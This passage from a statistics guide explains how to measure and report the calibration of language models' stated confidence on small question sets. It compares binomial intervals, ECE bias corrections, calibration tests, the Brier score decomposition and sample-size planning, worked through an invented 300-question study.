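$$\theta_{\text{lower}}=B(0.025;\,s,\,n-s+1),\qquad \theta_{\text{upper}}=B(0.975;\,s+1,\,n-s),$$

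where $B(q;a,b)$ is the value below which a share $q$ of the Beta distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$ lies. If no answers are correct the lower end is 0, and if all are correct the upper end is 1.

The third method is Bayesian. It starts by treating every accuracy from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then updates on the answers to get a Beta distribution with parameters $1+s$ and $1+n-s$. The interval runs from the 2.5% quantile of this distribution to the 97.5% quantile. Given the starting assumption, the true accuracy has a 95% probability of being in the interval.

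The next table compares the four methods. The last two columns give their coverage, the share of samples in which the interval contains the true accuracy, for a model that is right 95% of the time. The coverage values are exact binomial calculations.

| Method | Interval for 11 of 20 | Interval for 20 of 20 | Coverage with 20 answers | Coverage with 60 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook (normal) | 33–77% | 100–100% | 64% | 81% |
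| Wilson | 34–74% | 84–100% | 92% | 97% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 32–77% | 83–100% | 98% | 99% |
| Beta posterior | 34–74% | 84–100% | 92% | 97% |

The four methods give nearly the same interval when 11 of 20 answers are correct, but they differ a great deal at the top of the scale. There, the textbook interval contains the true accuracy far less often than its nominal 95%, even with 60 answers. Coverage for the Wilson and Beta-posterior intervals is sometimes a little below 95% and sometimes above it, because the number of correct answers must be a whole number. Clopper-Pearson guarantees at least 95% coverage for every true accuracy, but its intervals are usually wider than necessary.

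### Coverage in simulations

Bowyer and colleagues tested these methods on simulated evaluations whose true accuracy they knew. They drew 100 true accuracies uniformly at random between 0 and 1. For each one, they generated 200 sets of independent right-or-wrong results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000 evaluations. They repeated the simulation five times with different random seeds. They calculated intervals at 100 nominal levels between 80% and 99.5% and counted how often each contained the true accuracy.

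With 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and its coverage was worse with fewer questions. Bootstrap intervals also fell short of 95%, even with 10,000 resamples. Wilson and Beta-posterior intervals stayed close to 95% coverage at all four sample sizes. The paper recommends either of them and describes Clopper-Pearson as too conservative.

The test somewhat favours the Beta posterior because the simulation drew the true accuracies from a uniform distribution, as that method assumes. Its average coverage is therefore correct by construction. In further simulations with mostly strong or mostly weak models, its coverage was generally still at least as good as the textbook interval's. The Wilson interval also did well, and it doesn't assume a uniform distribution. The 92.5% figure is an average over all accuracies from 0 to 1, but most answers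 in a calibration study of a capable model fall near the top of that range, where the textbook interval does much worse.

Wilson intervals are a sensible default for a reliability diagram. Standard statistical software includes them, and they do not require a prior.

### The six bins of the invented study

The Wilson intervals for the 300 questions are as follows. The last column shows wider intervals that allow for reading all six bins together.

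| Stated confidence | Correct | Accuracy | 95% Wilson interval | Widened for six bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11 of 20 | 55.0% | 34–74% | 28–79% |
| 60% | 14 of 25 | 56.0% | 37–73% | 31–78% |
| 70% | 23 of 35 | 65.7% | 49–79% | 44–83% |
| 80% | 45 of 60 | 75.0% | 63–84% | 58–87% |
| 90% | 85 of 100 | 85.0% | 77–91% | 73–92% |
| 95% | 55 of 60 | 91.7% | 82–96% | 77–97% |

Every 95% interval contains the stated confidence, so no bin on its own shows that the model is miscalibrated. But the data are also compatible with serious miscalibration. In the 80% bin, the true accuracy could be as low as 63%, or 17 points of overconfidence. Even in the largest bin, which has 100 answers, the model could still be overconfident by 13 points. In the 50% bin, the true accuracy could be anywhere from a third to nearly three quarters.

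Accuracy is below the stated confidence in five of the six bins. Separate intervals do not account for this pattern, but a measure calculated over all 300 answers can detect overconfidence that is not clear from any single bin.

### Reading several bins together

A 95% interval misses the true value in 5% of samples. With six independent intervals, all six are right with probability $0.95^6$, or about 74%, so at least one misses in about 26% of studies. If only one bin out of six has an interval that excludes the stated confidence, that is therefore weak evidence of miscalibration at that level. Splitting the results into five subjects with six bins each gives 30 intervals, and at least one of them misses in about 79% of studies.

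The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% error among the intervals. Each of the six then has an error rate of 0.83%, and the multiplier $z$ in the Wilson formula rises from 1.96 to 2.64. This keeps the chance that at least one interval misses the true accuracy to about 5% or less, but makes the intervals roughly 30% wider. For 100 answers given at 90% confidence, the interval would exclude 90% if 84 or fewer were correct without the correction, or 82 or fewer with it.

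Researchers who chose one confidence bin before the test, such as the 90% answers that a product will show without checking, can use the ordinary interval for that bin. They need the correction when they search all the bins for a problem.

### Larger bins, equal-count bins and omitted bins

Merging neighbouring bins gives narrower intervals. The 50%, 60% and 70% levels together have 80 answers, with a mean confidence of 61.9%. Of these, 48 are correct, an accuracy of 60%. The Wilson interval for the accuracy is 49% to 70%, about half as wide as the one for the 50% level alone.

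Merging bins hides whether accuracy rises with confidence inside the merged bin. Suppose the model had instead got 16 of 20 right at 50% confidence, 14 of 25 at 60% and 18 of 35 at 70%. Its accuracy would have fallen from 80% to 51% as its confidence rose, but the merged bin would look the same. Researchers should choose the bin boundaries before they see which answers are correct, because otherwise they could keep merging bins until the errors cancel.

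Equal-count bins make the intervals similar in width. *Validation of uncertainty quantification metrics*, a 2023 primer on predictions of numerical quantities, notes that some researchers prefer equal counts and others equal widths, and that either can be defended depending on how the uncertainties are distributed. Stated confidences are harder to divide into equal counts because so many are tied. Six bins of 50 in the invented study would put all the answers at 50% and 60% in the first bin, along with five of the 35 at 70%. If a program takes the first five in the file and the file starts with easy questions, the first bin will look more accurate than it should. Three of the six bins would also have almost the same mean confidence (90%, 91% and 95%), while all the answers from 50% to 60% would be in one bin.

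Some papers leave small bins out of the diagram. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, tested a small classification model on 1,065 items and omitted bins with fewer than nine items from its reliability diagrams. They drew larger markers for fuller bins, so readers can see how much of the data each remaining point represents. Omitting small bins keeps readers from focusing on a point based on three answers, but it also removes evidence, usually from the low and middle confidence levels, where data is scarcest.

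With a minimum of 30 answers per bin, the invented study would lose its 50% and 60% bins. The 50% bin is the only one in which the model was underconfident, so all remaining points would lie below the diagonal, and the calibration gap for the answers shown would be +4.5 points instead of +3.8. It is better to plot the small bins with their long intervals, or at least to state how many answers were left out and include them in the overall figures.

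### Consistency bars

Weather forecasters faced the same problem decades ago. Bröcker and Smith (2006), in *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams*, proposed showing how far the points would stray from the diagonal if the forecasts were reliable. For a study of stated confidence, the basic procedure has three steps:

1. Keep the stated confidences as they are and draw a new outcome for every answer, so that an answer with 80% confidence has an 80% chance of being correct.
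2. Calculate the accuracy in each bin from these simulated outcomes.
3. Repeat this several thousand times and draw a vertical bar on the diagonal that covers the middle 95% of the simulated accuracies for each bin.

A point outside its bar would be unusual for a calibrated model. When each bin holds a single confidence level, the binomial distribution gives the bars directly. In the invented study, they run from 6 to 14 correct answers out of 20 at the 50% level, from 42 to 54 out of 60 at 80%, and from 84 to 95 out of 100 at 90%. The model answered 11, 45 and 85 correctly, which are all within the bars, though 85 is only just inside.

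These bars are still informative where the textbook interval fails, such as in a bin with 20 correct answers out of 20, because their length depends on the stated confidence and not on the observed accuracy. They usually lead to the same conclusion as Wilson intervals, which also use the spread expected at a candidate accuracy. But the bar gives no range for the true accuracy, and readers can easily mistake a point inside it for proof of good calibration. In a small bin the bar is long, so a badly calibrated model's accuracy will often fall inside it too.

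Checking several consistency bars at once also raises the chance of a false alarm. *Reliable Probability Forecast of Solar Flares* (2020) takes a point outside a 95% bar as grounds for rejecting perfect reliability. With the six bins above, a perfectly calibrated model would have at least one point outside its bar in about 17% of studies. The figure would be about 26% if each bar covered exactly 95%, but the bars end at whole numbers of answers and so cover slightly more. Wider bars reduce false alarms. *Why do some probabilistic forecasts lack reliability?* (2019) used 99% bars on simulated forecasts that were reliable by construction, and all the points fell inside.

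### Monotone reliability curves

Another approach chooses the bins from the data, assuming that accuracy never falls as confidence rises. To show the problem with choosing bins by hand, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, plotted 86 daily forecasts of rain in Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 bins of equal width. The three reliability diagrams differed drastically, and the one with ten bins had a sharp spike near 25% that came from a sparse bin.

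Their method, the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, works through the confidence levels from lowest to highest. Wherever accuracy falls from one level to the next, the algorithm merges the two levels and assigns both their combined accuracy, repeating until the curve never falls. In the invented study, accuracy already rises at every step, so the curve passes through the six original points. If the model had got 13 of 20 right at the 50% level instead of 11, accuracy would fall from 65% to 56% at the next level. The algorithm would then merge the two and assign 27 correct out of 45, or 60%, to both.

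This removes the arbitrary choice of bins, so two researchers with the same data will draw the same curve. It also suits the round numbers that language models give, because halving the error in the curve takes about four times as many answers when forecasts take only a few distinct values, compared with about eight times as many when almost every forecast is different.

The drawback is that the method assumes a rising curve. Dimitriadis and colleagues defend this assumption on the grounds that practitioners routinely dismiss falling curves as artifacts. The assumption is reasonable for an established weather forecast but less certain for a language model, whose stated confidence may carry little information. In the earlier example, where accuracy fell from 80% to 51% as confidence rose from 50% to 70%, the algorithm would merge all three levels at 60% and hide the fall. Researchers should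 therefore show the unmerged counts next to the curve.

Dimitriadis and colleagues offer two kinds of band to show the uncertainty in a monotone curve: consistency bands around the diagonal and confidence bands around the curve itself. In simulations with 1,000 datasets per setting, their 90% bands generally had the right coverage or slightly more. Both kinds require that the answers be independent, or at least that their order carry no information.

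### A gap of exactly zero from five questions

In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model to state its confidence more accurately. An appendix gives the trained model's results on 500 questions by confidence bin. The table below reverses the sign of the paper's gaps so that a positive gap means overconfidence. The confidence column is calculated from the paper's pass rates and gaps.

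| Confidence bin | Questions | Mean confidence | Pass rate | Calibration gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to under 10% | 22 | 0% | 0.0% | 0.0 |
| 10% to under 20% | 97 | 10% | 6.6% | +3.4 |
| 20% to under 30% | 137 | 20% | 14.0% | +6.0 |
| 50% to under 70% | 182 | 60% | 37.6% | +22.4 |
| 70% to under 90% | 5 | 80% | 80.0% | 0.0 |
| 90% to 100% | 57 | 90% | 77.9% | +12.1 |

The model appears perfectly calibrated at 80% confidence, but the interval on that result depends on what the pass rate measures. A rate of 6.6% on 97 questions would mean 6.4 correct answers, so the rate cannot come from one answer per question, marked right or wrong. The rates appear to average several answers to each question, and a neighbouring table in the paper reports how much confidence varied within a question. If every question had the same number of answers, five is the smallest number that fits all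 six rates.

The 80% in the small bin therefore may not mean four correct answers out of five. If it did, the Wilson interval would run from 38% to 96%, and the model could be overconfident by 42 points or underconfident by 16. Averaging repeated answers can make the result more precise, but it cannot add new questions. In the best case, all five questions are equally hard for the model, and five answers to each would count as 25 independent answers. The interval would still run from 61% to 91%.

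An exact match between confidence and accuracy is also weak evidence of calibration in a bin of five questions. With one answer per question, a model that is right 80% of the time would get exactly four out of five in 41% of samples. A model that is right only 60% of the time, and so overconfident by 20 points, would do so in 26%.

The 0% accuracy in the lowest bin is based on more questions, since the model answered none of the 22 correctly. The textbook interval would again have no width, while the Wilson interval goes up to 15%.

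The bins on either side of the five questions at 80% confidence are more informative. If each question counts as a single answer, which is cautious when the rates are averages, the Wilson intervals for the pass rate are 31% to 45% at 60% confidence and 66% to 87% at 90% confidence. Both intervals exclude the stated confidence, and the one at 60% still does after a correction for six bins. It would be surprising if the model were well calibrated at 80% but overconfident on either side. Merging the five questions with the 57 in the top bin gives a mean confidence of 89%, a pass rate of 78% and a gap of +11 points.

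## Choosing a summary measure that a small sample can support

In the invented study, the ECE of 4.5 points and the calibration gap of +3.8 points both summarise all 300 answers and are similar in size, but chance affects them differently. Across samples of 300 answers, a perfectly calibrated model would have an average gap of zero and an average ECE of about 4.0 points.

### Chance-level ECE

If a model is calibrated, the number of correct answers in a bin of $n_b$ answers at stated confidence $p_b$ has mean $n_b p_b$ and variance $n_b p_b(1-p_b)$. Some samples have more correct answers than the mean and others have fewer, and these differences average to zero. ECE uses the absolute differences, which cannot cancel, so its average is positive even for a perfectly calibrated model.

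The size of this average follows from the normal approximation. A normal variable with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$ has an average absolute value of $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about $0.80\sigma$. Adding up the bins and dividing by the number of questions $n$ gives

$$\text{chance-level ECE} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_b \sqrt{n_b\,p_b(1-p_b)}.$$

In the invented study, the six standard deviations are 2.24, 2.45, 2.71, 3.10, 3.00 and 1.69 answers, or 15.2 in total. Multiplying the total by 0.80 gives 12.1 answers out of 300, so a calibrated model would have an average ECE of 4.0 points. An exact binomial calculation gives the same result. The observed ECE of 4.5 points is unremarkable, because a calibrated model would have an ECE at least that high in more than a third of samples.

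The next table shows how chance-level ECE changes with the number of questions and bins, for the same mix of confidences. The three-bin column merges 50% to 70% into one bin and 90% to 95% into another. The twelve-bin column assumes a model with twice as many confidence levels, and its figures are rough for the smallest samples.

| Questions | 1 bin | 3 bins | 6 bins | 12 bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
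| 50 | 4.1 | 7.1 | 9.9 | 14.0 |
| 100 | 2.9 | 5.0 | 7.0 | 9.9 |
| 300 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| 3,000 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.8 |

The chance-level ECE halves with four times as many questions and roughly doubles with four times as many bins. If the invented study reported a separate ECE for each of five subjects, with 60 questions each, a calibrated model's ECE would average about 9 points in each subject. The chance level also depends on the model's confidences, because $p(1-p)$ is largest at 50%, so two calibrated models can have different chance levels on the same questions.

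It is tempting to subtract the chance level from the observed ECE, but this overcorrects when the model really is miscalibrated. Suppose 60 answers have a stated confidence of 80%:

| True accuracy | True absolute gap (points) | Average measured absolute gap (points) | Bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| 75% | 5 | 6.1 | 1.1 |
| 65% | 15 | 15.0 | 0.0 |

When the true gap is large, chance almost never reverses its direction, so errors in the estimate cancel out as usual. The subtraction would give the invented model an ECE of 0.5 points, but that estimate is fair only if the model is nearly calibrated, which is what the study is meant to test.

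*The Confidence Trap* (2026), a study of gender bias in language models, illustrates that small samples inflate ECE less when a model is badly calibrated. It drew 100 random subsets of each size from 771 test items. The average ECE fell only from 0.263 with 50 items to 0.240 with 500. The standard deviation between subsets fell from 0.038 to 0.008, but 0.008 is too low because subsets of 500 drawn from 771 items share most of their items. Corrected for this overlap, the standard deviation for independent samples of 500 would be about 0.013.

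### Equal-count bins, the sweep and the debiased estimator

Measuring the bias of an estimator requires a model whose true calibration error is known. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, created such models by simulation:

1. They took the outputs of ten image classifiers and fitted one curve to the distribution of confidences and another to accuracy at each confidence.
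2. They calculated the true calibration error from the fitted curves.
3. They drew 1,000 artificial datasets of a given size from the curves, applied each estimator, and compared its average with the true error.

They measured error as a root mean square, which gives large misses more weight than ECE does, so their percentages are not directly comparable with the ECE values above.

In one simulation, a perfectly calibrated model gave 200 answers, which were sorted into 15 bins of equal width. Over a million runs, the measured calibration error was systematically far from zero. In another simulation with 200 answers, a measured error of 12% could come from a true error of either 5% or 8%, depending on how the confidences were distributed. Even with 5,000 answers, the measured error of a perfectly calibrated model could be about 2%.

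Bins with equal numbers of answers consistently had less bias than bins of equal width, partly because the errors were squared. By chance alone, each occupied bin adds about $p_b(1-p_b)/n$ to the mean squared error, however few answers it holds. Most of the classifiers' confidences were close to 100%, so equal-width bins in the middle of the scale, where $p_b(1-p_b)$ is large, held only a few answers. Equal-count bins may not have this advantage with ordinary ECE or round-number confidences. In the invented study, six bins of 50 answers would have a chance-level ECE of 4.0 points, the same as the six original bins.

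Roelofs and colleagues also proposed the monotonic sweep, which chooses the number of equal-count bins automatically. It starts with two bins and adds one at a time until accuracy falls from one bin to the next higher-confidence bin, then uses the previous number of bins. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* uses this kind of rule. In the invented study, accuracy rises with each confidence level, so a sweep over the six levels would keep them all and still give 4.5 points.

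On the simulated classifiers, the sweep's average absolute bias was about 30% lower than a debiased estimator's, which subtracts an estimate of the chance error in each bin. The debiased estimator did better for perfectly calibrated models, because the sweep used too many bins when four or fewer would have been best. So the better choice depends on how miscalibrated the researcher expects the model to be. Both methods had less bias than the usual 15 equal-width bins.

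The simulations also tested how often these measures detect miscalibration. With fewer than 500 answers, they reliably detected only true errors above 10%, and an error of 2% required more than 10,000 answers. Part of this weakness comes from the measures, because a simple test of the calibration gap would detect a 10% error in this simulation almost every time with 500 answers. The simulated model was overconfident at every confidence level, and its confidence was spread evenly from 0% to 100%, so a 10% error corresponds to a gap of about 9 points. The standard error of the gap at that sample size is about 1.8 points.

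### The debiased squared error

Bias is easier to remove from squared errors than from absolute ones. With a fixed number of answers in a bin, the expected value of any statistic based on the number correct is a polynomial in the true accuracy $\theta$. The squared difference $(p-\theta)^2$ is also a polynomial, so it can have an unbiased estimator. The absolute difference $|p-\theta|$ has no unbiased estimator because it has a corner at $\theta=p$, and no polynomial has a corner. *V-ECE* (2026), which proposes a new way to estimate calibration errors, proves this and also proves that cross-validation gives a lower bound.

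A simple version of cross-validation shows why the result is a lower bound. It uses half of the answers to decide whether each bin looks overconfident or underconfident, then measures the gap in that direction on the other half. If the guessed direction is wrong, the measured gap is negative on average, so the procedure underestimates ECE. But with bins of 20 answers, many of the guesses would be wrong.

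Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, analysed a debiased squared error that meteorologists had introduced earlier. With $\hat\theta_b$ as the observed accuracy in bin $b$, it is

$$\hat{\mathcal{E}}^2=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{n}\left[(p_b-\hat\theta_b)^2-\frac{\hat\theta_b(1-\hat\theta_b)}{n_b-1}\right].$$

The first term in the brackets is the observed squared gap, and the second is a correction that estimates how much of it comes from sampling error. In the 80% bin of the invented study, the squared gap is 0.0025 and the correction is $0.1875/59$, or 0.0032, so chance can account for the whole gap. Across all six bins, the weighted squared gap is 0.00207 and the correction is 0.00382, which leaves an estimate of −0.00175.

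An unbiased estimate of squared error must sometimes fall below zero if the true value is zero, even though the true value can never be negative. Replacing negative values with zero biases the estimate upward again, so researchers who average the estimate over several models or subjects should keep the negative values. With 300 questions, the debiased estimate is also very imprecise. If the invented model were perfectly calibrated, the estimate would have a standard deviation of about 0.0021 between samples, nearly as large as the 0.0025 that a real error of five points in every bin would add to its average.

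Kumar and colleagues' main result is about how many answers are needed to estimate the squared error to within half its true value. That number grows in proportion to the number of bins $B$ for the uncorrected estimate, apart from a logarithmic factor, but only with $\sqrt{B}$ for the debiased estimate. Going from 6 bins to 24 therefore quadruples the number of answers needed for the uncorrected estimate and doubles it for the debiased one.

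Each bin adds a bias of about $1/n$ to the uncorrected estimate, and these biases accumulate. Debiasing removes most of them, and the random errors that remain partly cancel across bins. The theorem does not give an actual number of questions, because it contains an unspecified constant. It also assumes that every bin has at least a $1/(2B)$ share of the answers. With six bins the minimum is 8.3%, so the invented study does not meet this assumption, because its 50% bin has only 6.7%.

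Using fewer bins reduces chance error but can hide real miscalibration. Kumar and colleagues prove that, apart from chance error, merging different confidences into bins can lower the measured calibration error but never raise it. On 25,000 ImageNet images, 15 bins gave a calibration error of about 0.02 for one recalibrated classifier, when the real error was at least twice as high. Giving each stated confidence its own bin avoids this problem.

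### Tests for miscalibration

A study may only need to establish whether the stated confidences are compatible with the results. The chi-square test divides each squared difference by the variance expected under perfect calibration:

$$\chi^2=\sum_b\frac{(\text{correct}_b-n_b p_b)^2}{n_b\,p_b(1-p_b)}.$$

The six bins of the invented study contribute 0.20, 0.17, 0.31, 0.94, 2.78 and 1.40, which add up to 5.8. A calibrated model would average 6, one for each bin, and would reach 5.8 or more in about 45% of samples. The test has six degrees of freedom because the model stated its confidences before anyone marked the answers. In the related Hosmer-Lemeshow test, which checks a logistic regression on the data used to fit it, the degrees of freedom are the number of bins minus two.

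Chi-square tests become unreliable when a bin's expected counts are very small. The 95% bin in the example has 60 answers, but only three are expected to be wrong. Researchers can avoid the approximation by repeatedly simulating outcomes for a calibrated model, as for the consistency bars, and calculating the measure each time. *A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations* (2025) points out that this approach works with any estimator of calibration error. In the invented study, a test at the 5% level would reject calibration only if the ECE reached about 6.5 points.

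*T-Cal* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2023) presents a calibration test for models whose confidences can take any value. The test calculates a debiased squared error at several bin widths and compares each result with its distribution under perfect calibration. It rejects calibration if any result is too large, so researchers do not have to choose a single bin width in advance.

The test requires the gap between confidence and accuracy to change smoothly along the confidence scale. Lee and colleagues prove that without enough smoothness, no test can detect miscalibration from a finite sample, because overconfidence and underconfidence could alternate too finely to show up in the data. For models that give only a limited set of confidence values, they recommend classical tests instead. Most confidences stated by language models are of this kind, so the chi-square test or a simulation is usually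 the better choice for a small study.

### Intervals for ECE

The ordinary bootstrap, which resamples the observed answers, gives misleading intervals for ECE when the true error is near zero. The observed answers already contain chance differences between confidence and accuracy, and resampling adds more. In the invented study, the bootstrap samples would have an average ECE of about 6.0 points, compared with 4.5 in the data, and the middle 95% would range from roughly 3 to 10 points. This interval excludes zero even though an ECE of 4.5 is ordinary for a calibrated model. Almost any data would give an interval that excludes zero, because resamples with no error in any bin are so rare.

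*A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* (Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) gives an interval for the squared error that deals with this problem. It starts from a debiased estimate, which is the same as the one above when each bin has a single confidence level. The interval is hard to construct because the estimate's random error shrinks at a rate that depends on whether the model is calibrated. The rate is $1/\sqrt{n}$ if the model is miscalibrated, as for most averages, and $1/n$ if it is calibrated and the bins stay the same as $n$ grows.

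The procedure therefore uses two variances. It uses the variance for a miscalibrated model to set the width of the interval, then adjusts the interval to exclude negative values. It uses the variance for a calibrated model to set a threshold, and the interval includes zero if the estimate is below that threshold. Taking the square root of both ends gives an interval for the root-mean-square error. In the invented study, the debiased estimate is negative, so the interval would include zero.

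In simulations with 100 answers, these 90% intervals had about the right coverage, while the bootstrap's coverage was far too low for models with small errors. Two other resampling methods had adequate coverage but much wider intervals. For a model that predicts Alzheimer's disease, the bootstrap interval was 3.0% to 11.3%, which suggests miscalibration. The new interval was 0% to 8.3%, and because it includes zero, it does not suggest miscalibration.

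Sun and colleagues also tested the stated confidence of four open language models on 100 multiple-choice questions about business ethics. The usual ECE with 20 bins was 37.3% for Llama-2-7b-chat, 13.9% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 9.0% for Qwen-3-8B and 7.2% for Qwen-3-14B. Only Llama-2-7b-chat was significantly miscalibrated. The two Qwen values are not surprising, since the chance-level ECE for 100 questions with the invented study's confidences would be 7.0 points. The interval for Llama-3-8B-Instruct includes zero, but with only 100 questions this is weak evidence that the model is well calibrated. The theory behind the interval also assumes that confidences are spread continuously over their whole range, so it does not fit a model that answers in multiples of five or ten.

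### Smoothed ECE

Smoothed ECE replaces bins with a moving average, so researchers don't have to choose bins. At each point on the confidence scale, it averages the differences between outcome and stated confidence, giving more weight to answers whose confidence is close to that point. It then adds up the absolute values of these averages along the scale. According to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), the weights follow a bell curve reflected at 0 and 1, and a fixed procedure sets the curve's width, called the bandwidth.

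Some researchers choose the bandwidth themselves. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) uses 0.05 for language models to make the results resemble an ECE with bins five points wide. In the invented study, this bandwidth gives about 4.3 points. A very narrow bandwidth would give the ordinary ECE of 4.5, and a very wide one would approach the absolute calibration gap of 3.8, because more errors in opposite directions would cancel.

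Smoothing reduces the effect of chance but does not remove it. With a bandwidth of 0.05, a calibrated model would still have an average smoothed ECE of about 3.0 points on these 300 questions. Voss (2026), in *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering*, prefers smoothed ECE because it is provably consistent, meaning the estimate approaches the true value as the sample grows. But a consistent estimate can still be biased in a sample of 300, so a study should simulate the chance level for smoothed ECE too.

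The theoretical guarantees are also loose at this scale. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* relates smoothed ECE to the distance to calibration, a measure of how far the confidences are from those of a calibrated predictor. If the true smoothed ECE were 4.3 points at a bandwidth of 0.05, that distance could be anywhere from 0.2 to 9.3 points. One advantage of the distance is that researchers can test it without assuming a particular distribution or a smooth curve. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (2025) proves this for the distance and for a metric it proposes, cutoff calibration error, which measures miscalibration over ranges of confidence.

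### The calibration gap and its standard error

The calibration gap is an average over questions, so its expected value equals the gap in the target population at any sample size, and it needs neither bins nor a correction for bias. This holds only if researchers keep the sign, because the absolute gap has a nonzero chance level, which is 1.7 points in the invented study, as the one-bin column above shows.

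If the model is calibrated, the gap has a standard error of

$$\text{SE}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i(1-p_i)}.$$

For the invented study this is $\sqrt{39.8}/300$, or 2.1 points. The gap is +3.8 points, plus or minus 4.1, a range that just includes zero. A calibrated model would have a gap at least this far from zero, in either direction, in about 7% of samples. The corresponding figure for the chi-square test is 45%. The gap test is more sensitive here because five bins miss in the same direction and their errors add up, whereas the chi-square test ignores direction.

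That standard error assumes the model is calibrated, which suits a test of whether the gap is zero. For an interval around the gap of a model that may be miscalibrated, a better standard error is the standard deviation of the 300 observed differences divided by $\sqrt{300}$. This gives 2.3 points, and a half-width of 4.5 points instead of 4.1. Both formulas assume the questions are independent.

The overall gap can hide overconfidence at some confidence levels and underconfidence at others, because the two cancel, so researchers can also calculate separate gaps for low and high confidence. In the invented study, the gap is +1.9 ± 10.5 points for the 80 answers given with 50% to 70% confidence and +4.5 ± 4.1 points for the 220 answers given with 80% or more.

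The second result is fragile evidence of overconfidence, despite its apparent significance. With the observed standard deviation, the half-width is about 4.8 points and the interval includes zero. Correcting for having tested two groups also makes the result non-significant. If the researchers chose the 80% cutoff after seeing that the low bins matched better, even the corrected test would produce false positives too often.

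### What the Brier score measures

The Brier score is also an average over questions, so it is unbiased in a random sample of any size. But calibration is only one of the things it measures. When each bin has a single confidence level, the score splits exactly into three parts:

$$\text{Brier}=\underbrace{\sum_b\frac{n_b}{n}(p_b-\hat\theta_b)^2}_{\text{miscalibration}}-\underbrace{\sum_b\frac{n_b}{n}(\hat\theta_b-\bar y)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{uncertainty}},$$

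where $\bar y$ is the overall accuracy. Resolution is the extent to which accuracy differs between confidence levels, which shows how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy and is largest at 50%. For the invented study,

$$0.1607=0.0021-0.0149+0.1735.$$

Miscalibration contributes about 1% of the score, which is 0.161 with a 95% interval of plus or minus 0.028. The half-width of that interval is more than ten times the miscalibration term. Chance also inflates the miscalibration and resolution terms. These errors and a small error in the uncertainty term cancel in the total score, but the miscalibration term is still inflated when a paper reports it alone.

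A good Brier score is therefore not evidence of good calibration. Suppose a model states 80% confidence for every question and is right 80% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.160, almost the same as the invented model's. Another model gives 240 answers at 95% confidence, of which 90% are right, and 60 answers at 40% confidence, of which 20% are right. It is overconfident by 8 points, but its Brier score is better, at 0.114, because its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones more effectively.

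This mixture is useful for testing whether the confidences help at all. The invented model's varying confidences improve the score by 0.013 over a constant confidence of 77.7%. The half-width of that improvement is also about 0.013, so even this advantage is borderline. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) recommends plotting calibration together with sharpness, the part of the score that calibration does not explain. Its comparison of two recalibration methods was much harder to read in smoothed-ECE plots, which leave out sharpness.

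### Matching the measure to the claim

The choice depends on what the study wants to establish:

| Claim | Suitable measure | Result for the invented study |
|---|---|---|
| The model is overconfident on average | Calibration gap with an interval | +3.8 ± 4.1 points; not established |
| The stated confidences are wrong somewhere | Chi-square test or simulated chance distribution | 5.8 on 6 degrees of freedom; no evidence |
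| Miscalibration has a certain size, in either direction | Debiased squared error with an interval | −0.00175; compatible with zero |
| Answers given at 90% confidence are right 90% of the time | Wilson interval for that bin | 77–91%; compatible with 90% |
| The confidences are more useful than a constant | Difference in Brier score | Better by 0.013 ± 0.013; borderline |

For most studies of a few hundred questions, the signed gap is the best main result. Overconfidence is the usual concern, and the gap shows whether the model is overconfident and by how much, with the least noise. Studies can also report a test across the bins, since overconfidence in some bins may cancel underconfidence in others and leave the gap near zero.

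ECE is still worth reporting because many earlier papers use it. It should come with the number of bins, the rule for choosing them and the chance-level ECE. For example, a reader can tell from "ECE 4.5 points, chance level 4.0" that the result is close to what a calibrated model would produce.

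## Setting the number of questions

The calibration gap has a simple standard error, so researchers can calculate before a study how many questions they need to measure the gap. They first have to decide what they want to claim and how small an error matters, and estimate how the model's confidence is likely to be spread. The calculations below are for one model that answers independent questions once each. Later sections cover the further steps needed for questions from shared sources, numbers per category and comparisons between models.

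### From a claim to a formula

The number of usable answers depends on the claim being tested. Every answer helps test whether the model is overconfident on average (whether its mean confidence exceeds its accuracy), but only answers given at 80% confidence help test whether such answers are right 80% of the time.

Choosing the smallest calibration error that matters is a practical judgment. Suppose a support service sends every answer given at 90% confidence without checking it. Five points of overconfidence would raise the share of wrong answers by half, from 10% to 15%. The same five points at 50% confidence may not matter if a person reviews those answers anyway. The gap measured in a pilot run is too imprecise to determine the smallest error that matters, because with 50 questions its standard error is about 5 points.

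A pilot is much better for estimating the spread of confidence. The spread enters the formula as $v$, the average of $p(1-p)$ over the answers, which is $39.8/300$ or 0.133 in the invented study. Since $v$ depends only on the stated confidences, nobody has to mark the pilot answers, and the main study can reuse the same questions. If only the mean confidence $m$ is known, $v$ is at most $m(1-m)$, which is 0.151 for a mean of 81.5%.

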